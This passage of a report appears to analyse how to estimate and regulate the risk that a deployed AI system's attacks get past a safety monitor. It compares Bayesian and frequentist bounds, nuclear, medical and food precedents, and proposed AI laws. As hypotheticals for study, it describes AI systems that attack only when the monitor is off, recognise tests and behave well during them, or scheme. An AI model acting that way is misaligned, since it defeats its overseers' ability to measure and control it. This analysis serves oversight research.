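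| Graders recognise attacks | They overlook half of them | 17 |
| Monitor runs on every task | It is off for 1% of tasks, chosen at random | 10 |

These failures are examples, and the developer should choose ones that fit the system. The result in the last row would be much worse if the system could tell when the monitor was off and attacked only then. The monitor would miss every attack, and the mean would be 167.

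The worst-case bound and the Bayesian mean should appear together, with the order depending on the decision. In this example they differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. Most of that gap comes from trusting the propensity test, and the table of assumptions shows what trusting it involves.

### Wording the result

The same number can be correct in one sentence and misleading in another.

| Interval | Correct | Misleading |
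| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence bound | "Our procedure gives a limit at or above the true expected number in at least 95% of repeated tests, if our assumptions hold. Here the limit is 110 missed attacks per million tasks." | "There is a 95% chance that fewer than 110 attacks will get past the monitor." |
| Credible interval | "Given our priors, our data and our assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the expected number of missed attacks per million tasks is below 34." | "Testing has shown with 95% certainty that fewer than 34 attacks will get past the monitor." |

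The misleading sentence about the confidence bound is an example of the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, because it presents 95% as the probability that the computed limit is correct. The misleading sentence about the credible interval attributes the result to the tests alone, although it also depends on the prior. With uniform priors instead of Jeffreys priors, the same tests would have given 57 instead of 34. Both sentences also omit the assumptions and present a limit on the expected number as a limit on the actual number, which varies by chance.

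The statement "We are 95% confident that this deployment is safe" would be wrong with either interval. It turns a limit on missed attacks into a judgement about safety, and it leaves out the doubts about the side-claims, which reduced 95% to 56% in the earlier calculation.

For executives with little technical background, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually where possible. A chart of the running example would need a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten. On an ordinary scale that reached 83,000, the figures of 8.7, 34 and 110 would all look like zero.

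## How nuclear, medical and food regulators handle the choice

Regulators in other fields have already decided which kind of estimate to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the mean of a Bayesian distribution with its regulatory limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts Bayesian trials but asks how often they would lead it to approve a bad product. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) switched from frequentist to Bayesian calculations in 2022 and still uses the cautious end of the resulting interval. Each agency could rely on evidence that AI developers mostly lack.

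### Nuclear power: comparing a mean with a limit

Reactor core damage is too rare to measure at any one plant, so analysts estimate its frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the chains of events that could cause it. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup systems all fail in one such event in 10,000, core damage from this cause would happen once in 200,000 years. Analysts can check the inputs much sooner, because power cuts and failures of single pumps and generators are common enough to count.

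Analysts often estimate the failure rates of components with Bayesian methods, which give usable results when data are sparse. In a set of slides, NRC lists the resources for this work, including a 2003 handbook on parameter estimation (NUREG/CR-6823), a reliability data system and a set of industry averages. If the prior has the weight of r failures in T hours, and a component then fails x times in t hours, the posterior mean is

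(r + x)/(T + t)

Suppose industry records give a prior equivalent to two failures in 200,000 hours, and a plant's own pump then runs for 50,000 hours without failing. The posterior mean is eight failures per million hours. An analyst who gave the industry records half as much weight would get 6.7. In the running example, the choice of prior changed the estimate by a factor of about 3,000. The pump estimate is more stable because similar pumps have failed elsewhere, and the analysts agree on roughly how often.

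The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) covers proposed changes to a reactor's licence, such as testing certain valves less often. The NRC looks at the increase in core damage frequency and, where necessary, the total frequency.

| Mean increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
| --- | --- |
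| Below 10^-6 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers the change only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | Does not normally consider the change |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower than those for core damage. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, would average one core damage event per century.

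The figure for comparison is the mean of the distribution that combines uncertainty in the inputs with any uncertainty about the model that the analyst has expressed as probabilities. The mean includes unlikely but severe possibilities that a 95th percentile can leave out, provided the analyst modelled them.

The NRC warns against calculating this mean as if the inputs were independent when they share one unknown failure rate, as two identical pumps do. AI analysts make the same error when they sample a model's disposition separately for each task.

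The mean does not cover every kind of uncertainty. NRC distinguishes uncertainty about parameters (such as failure rates), about the model, and about completeness (whatever the analysis leaves out). For model uncertainty, the licensee, which is the company that runs the plant, must identify alternative assumptions that would make the result less acceptable. It must then recalculate the risk under each one or explain why that assumption doesn't apply. The change should generally still meet the guidelines under these alternatives. The search need not be exhaustive, because an alternative counts as reasonable only if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. This search is narrower than the one in conservative Bayesian inference.

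Completeness uncertainty is harder to handle because the size of a risk left out of the analysis is unknown. The NRC gives the influence of organisational performance on risk as an example. A licensee can extend the analysis, accept a stricter limit, argue that the missing part is too small to matter, or redesign the proposed change so that the missing part doesn't affect the decision.

The NRC calls the lines between its regions "intentionally blurry" and does not base its decisions on the numbers alone. It expects the plant to keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and to monitor the effects of the change. When the calculated risk is very small compared with the guideline, a simple bounding analysis may be enough.

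### Medicine: Bayesian trials with frequentist checks

A Bayesian medical trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability of a claim is high enough. For a device that might cause death or serious disability, the claim could be that the rate of such events is below a target. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) mentions 90%, 95% and 99% as reasonable degrees of certainty. The company and FDA agree on the required probability before the trial.

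FDA also recommends that the company report a frequentist quantity, the trial's type I error rate, which is the probability of approving a device that is ineffective or unsafe. The company can estimate it by simulation:

1. Fix the prior, the sample size, any interim analyses and the rule for success.
2. Set the true rate to a borderline value at which FDA should not approve the device.
3. Simulate the trial many times and count the share of successes, which is the type I error rate.
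4. Repeat the simulation with rates at which FDA should approve the device, to find how often the trial would wrongly fail a good one.

The recommendation isn't legally binding, but FDA considers the error rates when it evaluates a submission. If the type I error rate is too high, FDA recommends changing the design or the model, for example by requiring a higher posterior probability or giving less weight to earlier data.

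The running example shows how much this check can matter. Suppose a regulator will approve an AI system if the posterior probability that it attacks on fewer than one task in 1,000 is at least 95%. The developer's prior puts half its weight on "never attacks" and spreads the other half according to the Jeffreys prior. Sixty tasks without an attack are then enough for approval. But a system that attacks on exactly one task in 1,000 has a 94% chance of passing, so the type I error rate is 94%.

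Demanding a posterior probability of 99% would raise the requirement to just over 400 clean tasks, and the borderline system would still pass 67% of the time. To cut that pass rate to 5%, the developer would need at least 2,995 tasks, the number given by the frequentist zero-failure formula. No prior can reduce that number, because the borderline system's chance of completing n tasks without a failure is 0.999^n.

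A strict limit on type I error can cancel the reduction in testing that the prior was supposed to provide. The FDA accepts that a looser limit may be appropriate when a company uses good prior information, and decides case by case how far to relax it. The dispute then shifts from the prior to the acceptable error rate, where it is easier to see.

The FDA also lists a less strict version of the check, which averages the type I error over the prior for bad devices instead of taking the borderline value. For the 60-task rule, the average is 5.4%, because the Jeffreys prior puts most of its probability for unsafe systems on those that attack often enough for 60 tasks to expose them. A developer could report either 94% or 5.4% for the same rule, but the lower figure depends on the prior that the check was meant to test.

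Two further checks look at the prior directly. FDA recommends that the prior probability of the claim be lower than the posterior probability required for success. In the 60-task design it is 51%, so the design passes. The other check calculates an effective sample size,

n × V₁/V₂

where n is the size of the new trial, V₁ is the variance of the estimate with a non-informative prior, and V₂ is the variance with the proposed prior. Anything above n counts as patients "borrowed" from earlier evidence. If V₁ comes from the Jeffreys prior, the 60-task design borrows about 540 imaginary tasks, nine times as many as the developer ran. FDA suggests that a prior may be too informative if it borrows more than the trial's own sample size.

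In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance for medicines, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which it marked as non-binding and not for implementation. Berry Consultants' *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* describes the main form of the draft's success criterion as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is usually the treatment effect, a is the effect it must exceed, and c is the required probability. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should state their success criteria explicitly, justify their priors, and evaluate the design's operating characteristics, such as its error rates, in advance.

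The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients to recruit. That reason for relying on earlier evidence is weaker for AI systems, because developers can usually run more tests.

### When earlier trials count as evidence

The FDA prefers priors that come from data. It warns that a prior based on expert opinion could delay or jeopardise approval if the agency's advisers disagree with that opinion. Slides hosted by the University of California, San Francisco, give some of the agency's reasons. Eliciting opinions is slow and difficult, and the FDA would find it hard to judge a subjective prior without using other companies' confidential information.

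Medical devices often have suitable earlier data because they work physically, their effects are usually local, and a new version may differ only slightly from the last. But FDA does not let a company simply pool old and new patients. It asks whether the trials are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has grounds to expect a higher or lower rate in the new trial than in the earlier ones. Suppose two earlier trials found adverse event rates of 5% and 7%. If nothing suggests whether the next rate will fall below, between or above those two, all three trials can be treated as exchangeable. Clinicians, engineers and statisticians contribute to this judgement.

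A hierarchical model lets the new trial borrow information from earlier ones. It borrows a lot if the results are similar and little or nothing if they differ greatly, which gives some protection against overly optimistic earlier results. The FDA also recommends including unfavourable studies, because a prior based only on successes would be biased.

### Food safety: a Bayesian interval with a cautious limit

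Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a substance and fit a curve to the results. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen small effect, such as a 10% increase in the risk of a disease. Higher doses do more harm, so the cautious choice is the lower end of the interval for the benchmark dose.

More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, recommend that EFSA use Bayesian methods to calculate the interval for the benchmark dose. They note that a Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to the unknown quantities themselves and can build on earlier knowledge. Benchmark dose software historically used frequentist methods, until advances in computing made Bayesian ones possible, according to the UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*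 (2026).

More recent work supports the change, at least for small studies. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports a case where the data carried little information. The frequentist bootstrap intervals depended heavily on how many times the data were resampled, while the Bayesian results were stable. In another case, a prior based on several historical studies improved the estimate.

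EFSA uses the lower limit of the benchmark dose, not the central estimate, as the starting point for a safe intake. Suppose the central estimate is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day and the lower limit is 12. Dividing 12 by the usual safety factor of 100, which allows for differences between animals and people and among people, gives an acceptable intake of 0.12. Using the central estimate would give 0.2. The safety factor affects the result far more than the choice between the central estimate and the lower limit.

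More and colleagues do not call for a general review of assessments made under the older methods, especially where people's exposure is less than a tenth of the safe level. The choice of method is unimportant when the margin is wide enough, as with the NRC's bounding analyses.

### Do the precedents carry over to AI?

The table sets each agency's figure beside its nearest counterpart in the running example.

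| Agency | Figure it uses | What it is compared with | Nearest figure in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | Posterior mean | Limits per reactor-year | 8.7 missed attacks per million tasks |
| FDA | Posterior probability of a claim, with error rates | A probability fixed before the trial | 98.6% that propensity is below one in 1,000, with a 5% type I error rate |
| EFSA | Lower limit on a dose, divided by a safety factor | People's exposure | 95th percentile of 34 missed attacks per million tasks, before any safety factor |

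Nuclear, medical and food regulators all use Jeffreys priors. An AI regulator could adopt any of their reporting formats, but those agencies trust the formats because of the evidence behind the numbers.

Nuclear analysts break a rare accident into more common failures. Multiplying a model's attack propensity by the monitor's miss rate looks similar, and the monitor's ten misses in 200 staged attacks resemble a failure record, but the 3,000 clean tasks do not. A regulator could collect attacks from many developers, as the nuclear industry collects pump failures, but a pump design stays in service for years, while developers retrain or replace models every few months. The NRC can also concentrate on the part of the plant that a proposal affects, whereas retraining can change a model's behaviour on every task.

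FDA's test of exchangeability is useful for assessing earlier AI models, and many would fail it. If experts expect a new model to be better at recognising tests, or more likely to scheme, they are predicting the direction of the difference, so the earlier models are not exchangeable with the new one unless the analyst can adjust for that difference. FDA also suggests checking statistically whether the gap between the new rate and the earlier ones is surprisingly large. This check has little power for attacks, because a series of models with no observed attacks shows no gaps.

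In food safety, toxicologists can raise the dose until an effect appears, so the benchmark dose usually lies within or close to the range they have observed, and they don't have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk directly. AI developers could try something similar by staging situations with increasingly strong incentives to attack and measuring the attack rate in each. This would help show which situations are dangerous, but to estimate risk at deployment scale, a developer would still need to know how often each situation occurs in use and whether the system responds to staged incentives as it would to real ones.

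Unlike pumps and chemicals, patients can behave differently because they are being tested. Trial designers often keep patients from knowing which treatment they received so that their expectations don't bias the results. The AI equivalent is making tests indistinguishable from real work, which solves only part of the problem if the system is strategic.

The error-rate check can include the possibility that a system recognises the test. Consider a system that attacks on one task in 1,000 when deployed but has a 10% chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout. It passes 3,000 tests about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if it never recognised them, and adding tests can't bring this below 10%. A regulator should ask developers to simulate such systems using several values for the chance of recognition. A table of error rates that leaves them out describes only systems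 that behave the same in tests as in deployment.

Regulators can use several of the agencies' procedures without a failure history. A regulator can ask the developer to fix the prior and the success rule before testing, report how much the prior affects the estimate, and recalculate the risk under less favourable assumptions. These steps make it easier to see when a prior is poorly supported, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

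The NRC's most useful idea for a system that may behave differently under test is to design the change so that the unknown part doesn't affect the decision. A developer could first deploy the AI system only on tasks where it has no access to passwords, outside networks or other systems, and where people can undo its mistakes. If 83,000 missed attacks per million tasks would be tolerable under those restrictions, the developer doesn't need a prior on attack propensity. The developer still needs evidence that the restrictions hold and that the monitor catches real attacks as often as staged ones.

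## Setting an AI risk threshold and testing an estimate against it

Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 missed attacks per million tasks but doesn't specify which estimate to compare with that limit. The developer in the running example could then use the same test results to argue either that the system meets the limit or that it exceeds it.

### What a threshold has to specify

To test an estimate against a threshold, a developer needs to know five things:

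- The harm to count, here a missed attack.
- The exposure, such as a million tasks, a year or a whole deployment. A system that performs 50 million tasks a year could meet the limit and still miss 500 attacks a year.
- The maximum rate, here 10 per million tasks.
- The statistic to compare with the maximum: a mean, a percentile or a confidence bound. For a percentile or a bound, the rule also has to give the level, such as 95%.
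- The prior, if the estimate is Bayesian, and who chooses it.

### The same results pass and fail

The table applies the limit of 10 to the 3,000 clean tasks and the 200 staged attacks.

| | Central estimate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequentist | 0, passes | 110, fails |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | 8.7, passes | 34, fails |

Both central estimates pass and both upper limits fail, so the outcome here depends on which of the two is tested, regardless of whether the analysis is Bayesian or frequentist. The Bayesian analyst who reports a mean of 8.7 also puts the chance that the expected number of missed attacks is above 10 at about 27%. A regulator who looks only at the mean accepts that chance, perhaps without knowing it.

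The prior can also change the result.

| Prior for attack propensity | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 17, fails | 54, fails |
| Jeffreys | 8.7, passes | 34, fails |
| Even across orders of magnitude | 1.4, passes | about 8, passes |
| Half "never", half Jeffreys | 0.09, passes | 0, passes |

The regulator's choice between the mean and the 95th percentile changes the result only under the Jeffreys prior. The system fails on both statistics under a more pessimistic prior and passes on both under the two more optimistic ones. A rule that specifies the statistic but lets the developer pick the prior therefore leaves much of the decision to the developer.

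### Arguments for the mean, the bound and a fixed prior

The mean suits a single decision-maker who knows the evidence and bears the consequences. Suppose a company uses the system for its own work. Each missed attack costs $50,000 to repair, and the system saves $500,000 over a million tasks, so the company breaks even at 10 missed attacks. With a mean of 8.7, it expects to lose $435,000 to attacks and come out $65,000 ahead. The mean already includes the chance that the rate is 34 or higher, so if the company refused to deploy because of the 95th percentile, it would be treating an unlikely outcome as the expected one.

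Means also add up across systems. If a regulator approves 100 systems, each with a mean of 8.7 missed attacks per million tasks, and the priors are sound, it can expect about 870 missed attacks by the time each system has performed a million tasks. The 95th percentiles add up to 3,400, but a total that high is extremely unlikely if the uncertainties about the systems are independent.

This argument assumes that harm is proportional to the number of missed attacks. A company that would go bankrupt after 50 missed attacks should average its losses, including the cost of bankruptcy, rather than the number of missed attacks. The argument also assumes that the same party gets the benefit and suffers the harm. If the developer gets the $500,000 benefit and other people bear the $435,000 harm, those people have no reason to accept the developer's calculation, especially if it rests on the developer's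 own prior.

An upper confidence bound puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without any tests, the bound on attack propensity is 100%, and only evidence can lower it. Under a rule based on the mean, a developer could pass without testing propensity. For example, suppose a developer's prior gives even odds to "never attacks" and "attacks on one task in 10,000". Combined with the monitor's test results, that prior gives a mean of 2.6 missed attacks per million tasks before any propensity tests. A Bayesian 95th percentile doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the prior.

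Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the developer has to defend one stated belief, and the regulator compares the highest mean consistent with that belief with the threshold. After the 3,000 clean tasks, that mean is below 10 for anyone who was at least 28% sure before testing that the system attacks on at most one task in 100,000. A regulator may find it easier to judge whether 28% is reasonable than to judge a whole prior.

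The case for having the regulator fix the prior is that developers with the same test results then get the same answer. Once the prior is fixed, the Bayesian rule also determines how much testing a system needs. With Jeffreys priors and a monitor that misses 10 of 200 staged attacks, a system needs 2,611 clean tasks for its posterior mean to fall to 10. With a uniform prior for propensity, it needs 5,222. The regulator can therefore choose a prior partly based on how much testing it wants to require, without claiming that the prior describes anyone's beliefs.

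A fixed prior leaves out what people know about a particular system. A model whose predecessors attacked real computers gets the same prior as one with a long clean record. The regulator could set a default prior and let developers argue for another, provided they report the results under both. Reviewers could then see how much a pass depended on the developer's prior.

### How often a safe system fails

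With 3,000 tasks and 200 staged attacks, no system, however safe, can pass a test that compares the combined frequentist bound with a limit of 10 missed attacks per million tasks. Even if the system never attacked and the monitor caught every staged attack, the bound would be about 22 per million.

If the monitor misses 10 of 200 staged attacks, the developer needs about 33,200 tasks without an attack to bring the bound down to 10. The next table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass, assuming independent tasks and a true miss rate of 5%. The mean rule uses Jeffreys priors and allows up to five attacks in a test of 33,200 tasks.

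| True missed attacks per million tasks | Passes mean rule, 3,000 tasks | Passes mean rule, 33,200 tasks | Passes bound rule, 33,200 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 1 | 94% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% | 4% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The bound rule rejects about half of the systems with a tenth of the permitted rate, and 96% of those with half the permitted rate. When there are few tests, the mean rule passes too many unsafe systems. With 3,000 tasks, it passes 30% of systems with twice the permitted rate. With 33,200 tasks, it passes fewer than 1% of them and still accepts most of the safe ones. The case for the bound rule is therefore strongest when developers have done little testing, which is also when it rejects the most safe systems.

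More testing reduces these false rejections, but it has to measure both the attack rate and the miss rate. With 330,000 tasks, the bound rule allows up to 24 attacks, so a system with one missed attack per million tasks almost always passes. A system with five missed attacks per million still fails 94% of the time, largely because the upper bound on the miss rate from 200 staged attacks is 9.0%, while the true rate is 5%. If the monitor were also tested on 2,000 staged attacks and missed 100, the upper bound would fall to about 6%, and this system would fail only about 10% of the time.

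Whether a regulator should accept many false rejections depends on what happens after a rejection. If the developer can run more tests and apply again, it loses time and money. If the system would benefit the public, a long delay also deprives people of that benefit, and a rule based only on upper bounds does not account for this loss.

### How developers can game each rule

A developer can game any limit on the rate per task by redefining the task. If the developer starts counting each of the ten steps in a job as a separate task, the rate falls from 8.7 per million to 0.87 per million, although the system does the same work. A limit on the total per deployment has a similar weakness, because the developer can divide one deployment into ten smaller ones. The regulator therefore has to define both a task and a deployment.

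Under the mean rule, a developer can choose a prior under which no test result would make the system fail. One example is a prior that allows only two attack rates, zero and one in 10,000 tasks. If the test found several attacks, all the probability would move to one in 10,000, which still gives only 5.2 missed attacks per million tasks. Even the 95th percentile would be only about 8. Before accepting a prior, a regulator should ask which test results would make the system fail, and reject the prior if there are none.

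A developer can game a frequentist bound by filling the test with harmless tasks. Suppose 30,000 of the 33,200 test tasks are simple questions that give the system no opportunity to attack. The calculated bound would still be 10, but only 3,200 tasks would test the dangerous part of the work. A developer could also run the test several times and report only a clean run. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The regulator can counter both tactics by drawing the tasks itself after the developer has frozen the system, and by requiring a record of every run.

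If the regulator fixed the prior, developers would have a reason to argue about how their models are categorised. For example, if updates to an existing model got a more favourable prior than new models, developers would describe more of their models as updates. They could also lobby for a more favourable prior, using technical arguments that few outsiders would follow.

Developers may also look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal for governments, calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. The problem would be severe for Bayesian estimates, because honest evaluators can hold very different priors. If five evaluators each had an independent 30% chance of producing an estimate below the limit, a developer who could consult all five and publish only one report would have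 an 83% chance of getting at least one estimate below the limit.

### What current laws and bills require

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

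California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm. It covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It leaves risk management largely to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check the claims.

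New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 mainly adds a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but needs a stated limit to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

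OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European and Californian rules, shows how one developer fills the gap. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. For loss of control, the middle tier includes models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI adds unspecified "safety margins" and judges holistically whether a model has reached a tier. The framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm, so the developer in the running example would have nothing to compare with 8.7 or 110.

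One of OpenAI's practices resembles testing an upper bound against a threshold. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This means safety has to be shown, not assumed. But without a stated confidence level, outsiders can't tell how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

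The most detailed proposal in the U.S. Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damages |
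| Causes covered | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Condition for suspending a model | An "imminent" risk, meaning present or impending | A "foreseeable, imminent" risk |
| Who can suspend it | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

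The FRONTIER Act gives exact figures for computing power, company revenue and fines, but its definitions contain no maximum probability or confidence level. Under those definitions, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-loss argument, so it suggests comparing means. Taken literally, and if money were the only concern, this test would accept a model with $2 billion in benefits even if it was certain to cause a $1 billion incident.

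The bill leaves the choice of methods to independent verification organisations, which would need a government licence. Applicants would have to submit their proposed metrics and methodologies to the Commerce Department, which could then require a particular statistic or prior, or require all evaluators to use the same ones. If the Secretary has published relevant assessment methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding of imminent risk that an emergency order requires.

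Anthropic's earlier framework would let an agency act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. One of its suggested safeguards against government overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If lawmakers adopted that safeguard, the prior would come from the developer or the evaluator, and the agency could not substitute a more pessimistic one.

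Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that the draft bill's limits are too high, because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also objects that the draft leaves out harms such as fraud. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Lowering the limit from 50 people to five would address part of Mother Jones' criticism, but officials would still have to decide how likely the harm must be.

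The word "foreseeable" doesn't specify which estimate to use, so lawyers could argue for any of the three in the running example. Suppose one missed attack in 10,000 leads to an incident above the legal limits. Over a million tasks, the Bayesian mean of 8.7 missed attacks then implies about a 0.09% chance of such an incident. The bound of 110 implies a chance of at most about 1.1%, and the worst-case bound of 83,000 allows a chance close to 100%.

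Two other federal proposals address catastrophic risk. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz have drafted one. The other, a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would produce estimates of that likelihood, but developers would also need to know which estimates are too high.

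None of these laws and bills appears to set a maximum probability of harm or a confidence level for showing that a system is below it. Levy and Perl, who reviewed the rules in the European Union, China and the United States, write that no major jurisdiction has yet decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

### A certification scheme with a numerical limit

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage scheme modelled on aviation. First, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations over which it must hold, ε. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system gets a certificate only if the bound is at or below δ. Levy and Perl compare δ with a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility, and argue that engineers and companies shouldn't set δ alone.

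The scheme specifies the maximum and puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it leaves open who sets the confidence level, and that choice can decide the result. If the limit were 900 attempted attacks per million tasks, the 3,000 clean tasks would pass at 90% confidence, with an upper bound of 767, but fail at 95%, with an upper bound of 998.

Levy and Perl calculate the bound with two existing tools for neural network classifiers. The first, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer after each change. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a change would cause an error. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

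Their worked example is a car's automatic braking system, with a limit of 10^-9 failures per operating hour. They divide this risk budget among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is how often the car encounters condition i. A condition that the car meets 1% of the time, with a failure probability of 10^-8, uses a tenth of the budget. An AI developer could divide a limit on missed attacks among kinds of task in the same way, so that a low miss rate on easy tasks would not obscure a high one on dangerous tasks.

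The example also shows why a threshold has to specify the exposure. The limit is per hour, but the tools estimate the probability that one altered image causes an error. At ten images a second, the system would make 36,000 classifications an hour. A failure probability of 10^-9 for each would mean up to 3.6 × 10^-5 failures per hour, 36,000 times the limit.

The required number of tests is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate this number in advance using Hoeffding's inequality. A limit of 10^-9 at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, even if the measured failure rate is zero. At a billion inputs a second, the test would take 73 years. The exact zero-failure formula gives about 4.6 billion inputs, but it applies to pass-or-fail results, not to gRoMA's averaged scores.

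Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that developers may have to abandon systems that are safe enough. They add that the normal distribution often fails to fit when language models receive text with typing errors, in which case the method gives no formal guarantee. In one such test, its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size equals 1,700 failures per million, which is 170 times the invented limit of 10 per million.

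If the normal distribution doesn't fit, the developer may narrow ε to a range of inputs where it does. This can produce a valid certificate for the smaller range, but the developer could also search for a range in which the system passes. The authority should therefore have to approve any change to ε and restrict deployment to the certified range.

The scheme treats failures as random events and excludes malicious attacks. An AI system that chooses when to attack does not fit that assumption, so such a certificate would provide little evidence about how likely the system is to attack. The two-stage structure would still work with another estimation method, because an authority can set the limit without deciding how to measure the risk.

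### What risk modellers disagree about

Jackson and colleagues are more doubtful about borrowing from aviation. They argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways an aircraft might fail, but can't do this for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended use. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, co-organised by people from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

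Many risk models give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Suppose the limit is 10 missed attacks per million tasks, and a model estimates 6 from two known strategies. The system seems to meet the limit, but if strategies nobody modelled would add another 7, the true total is 13. Reporting the model's 95th percentile doesn't fix this, because that percentile also covers only the two strategies. A lower bound above the threshold can show that a system fails, but showing that it passes requires an estimate of the risk the model leaves out.

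A lower bound can still be useful for other decisions, such as choosing which safeguard to improve first. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect the field to need several models, each suited to a different question. They think thresholds that a regulator sets in advance will probably require simpler and more repeatable models.

They also suggest combining models, as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. This works less well when nobody has observed the event. In the running example, a simple average of the estimates from the seven priors is about 4 missed attacks per million tasks. Weighting each prior by how well it predicted the clean test lowers the average to 0.9, because the priors that predicted it best put most of their probability on few or no attacks. The weights for weather models are based on many observed outcomes, while these are based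 on a single test that could not distinguish between low attack rates. For a threshold, a regulator would learn more from the highest estimate and the reasons for it.

The workshop participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can represent how one step in an attack affects the next, but the number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is often good at others. Many participants doubted that the available data could support more complexity.

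The participants also disagreed about who should supply estimates when there are no data. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce, and the participants were unsure whether skilled general forecasters could replace them. Some wanted to use language models as simulated experts, while others worried that nobody had shown the models' estimates to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues also worry that this would be circular, because the systems producing the estimates would resemble those being assessed. In a threshold test, a model that tends to hide its own attacks might also understate how often such models attack.

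Participants also discussed who should build the models. Some thought developers should produce the first version and outside evaluators should challenge it with independent information. This would use the developer's knowledge of the system, but evaluators could challenge a prior effectively only if they were allowed to replace it and publish the new result. Participants also heard a warning against letting the same organisation help a developer with a model and later audit it.

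The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally favoured updating it after important changes, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. A regulator could write such triggers into the threshold. In the running example, one confirmed attack during deployment would justify a new estimate, and the regulator would have to decide in advance whether the system may keep running until the new estimate is ready.
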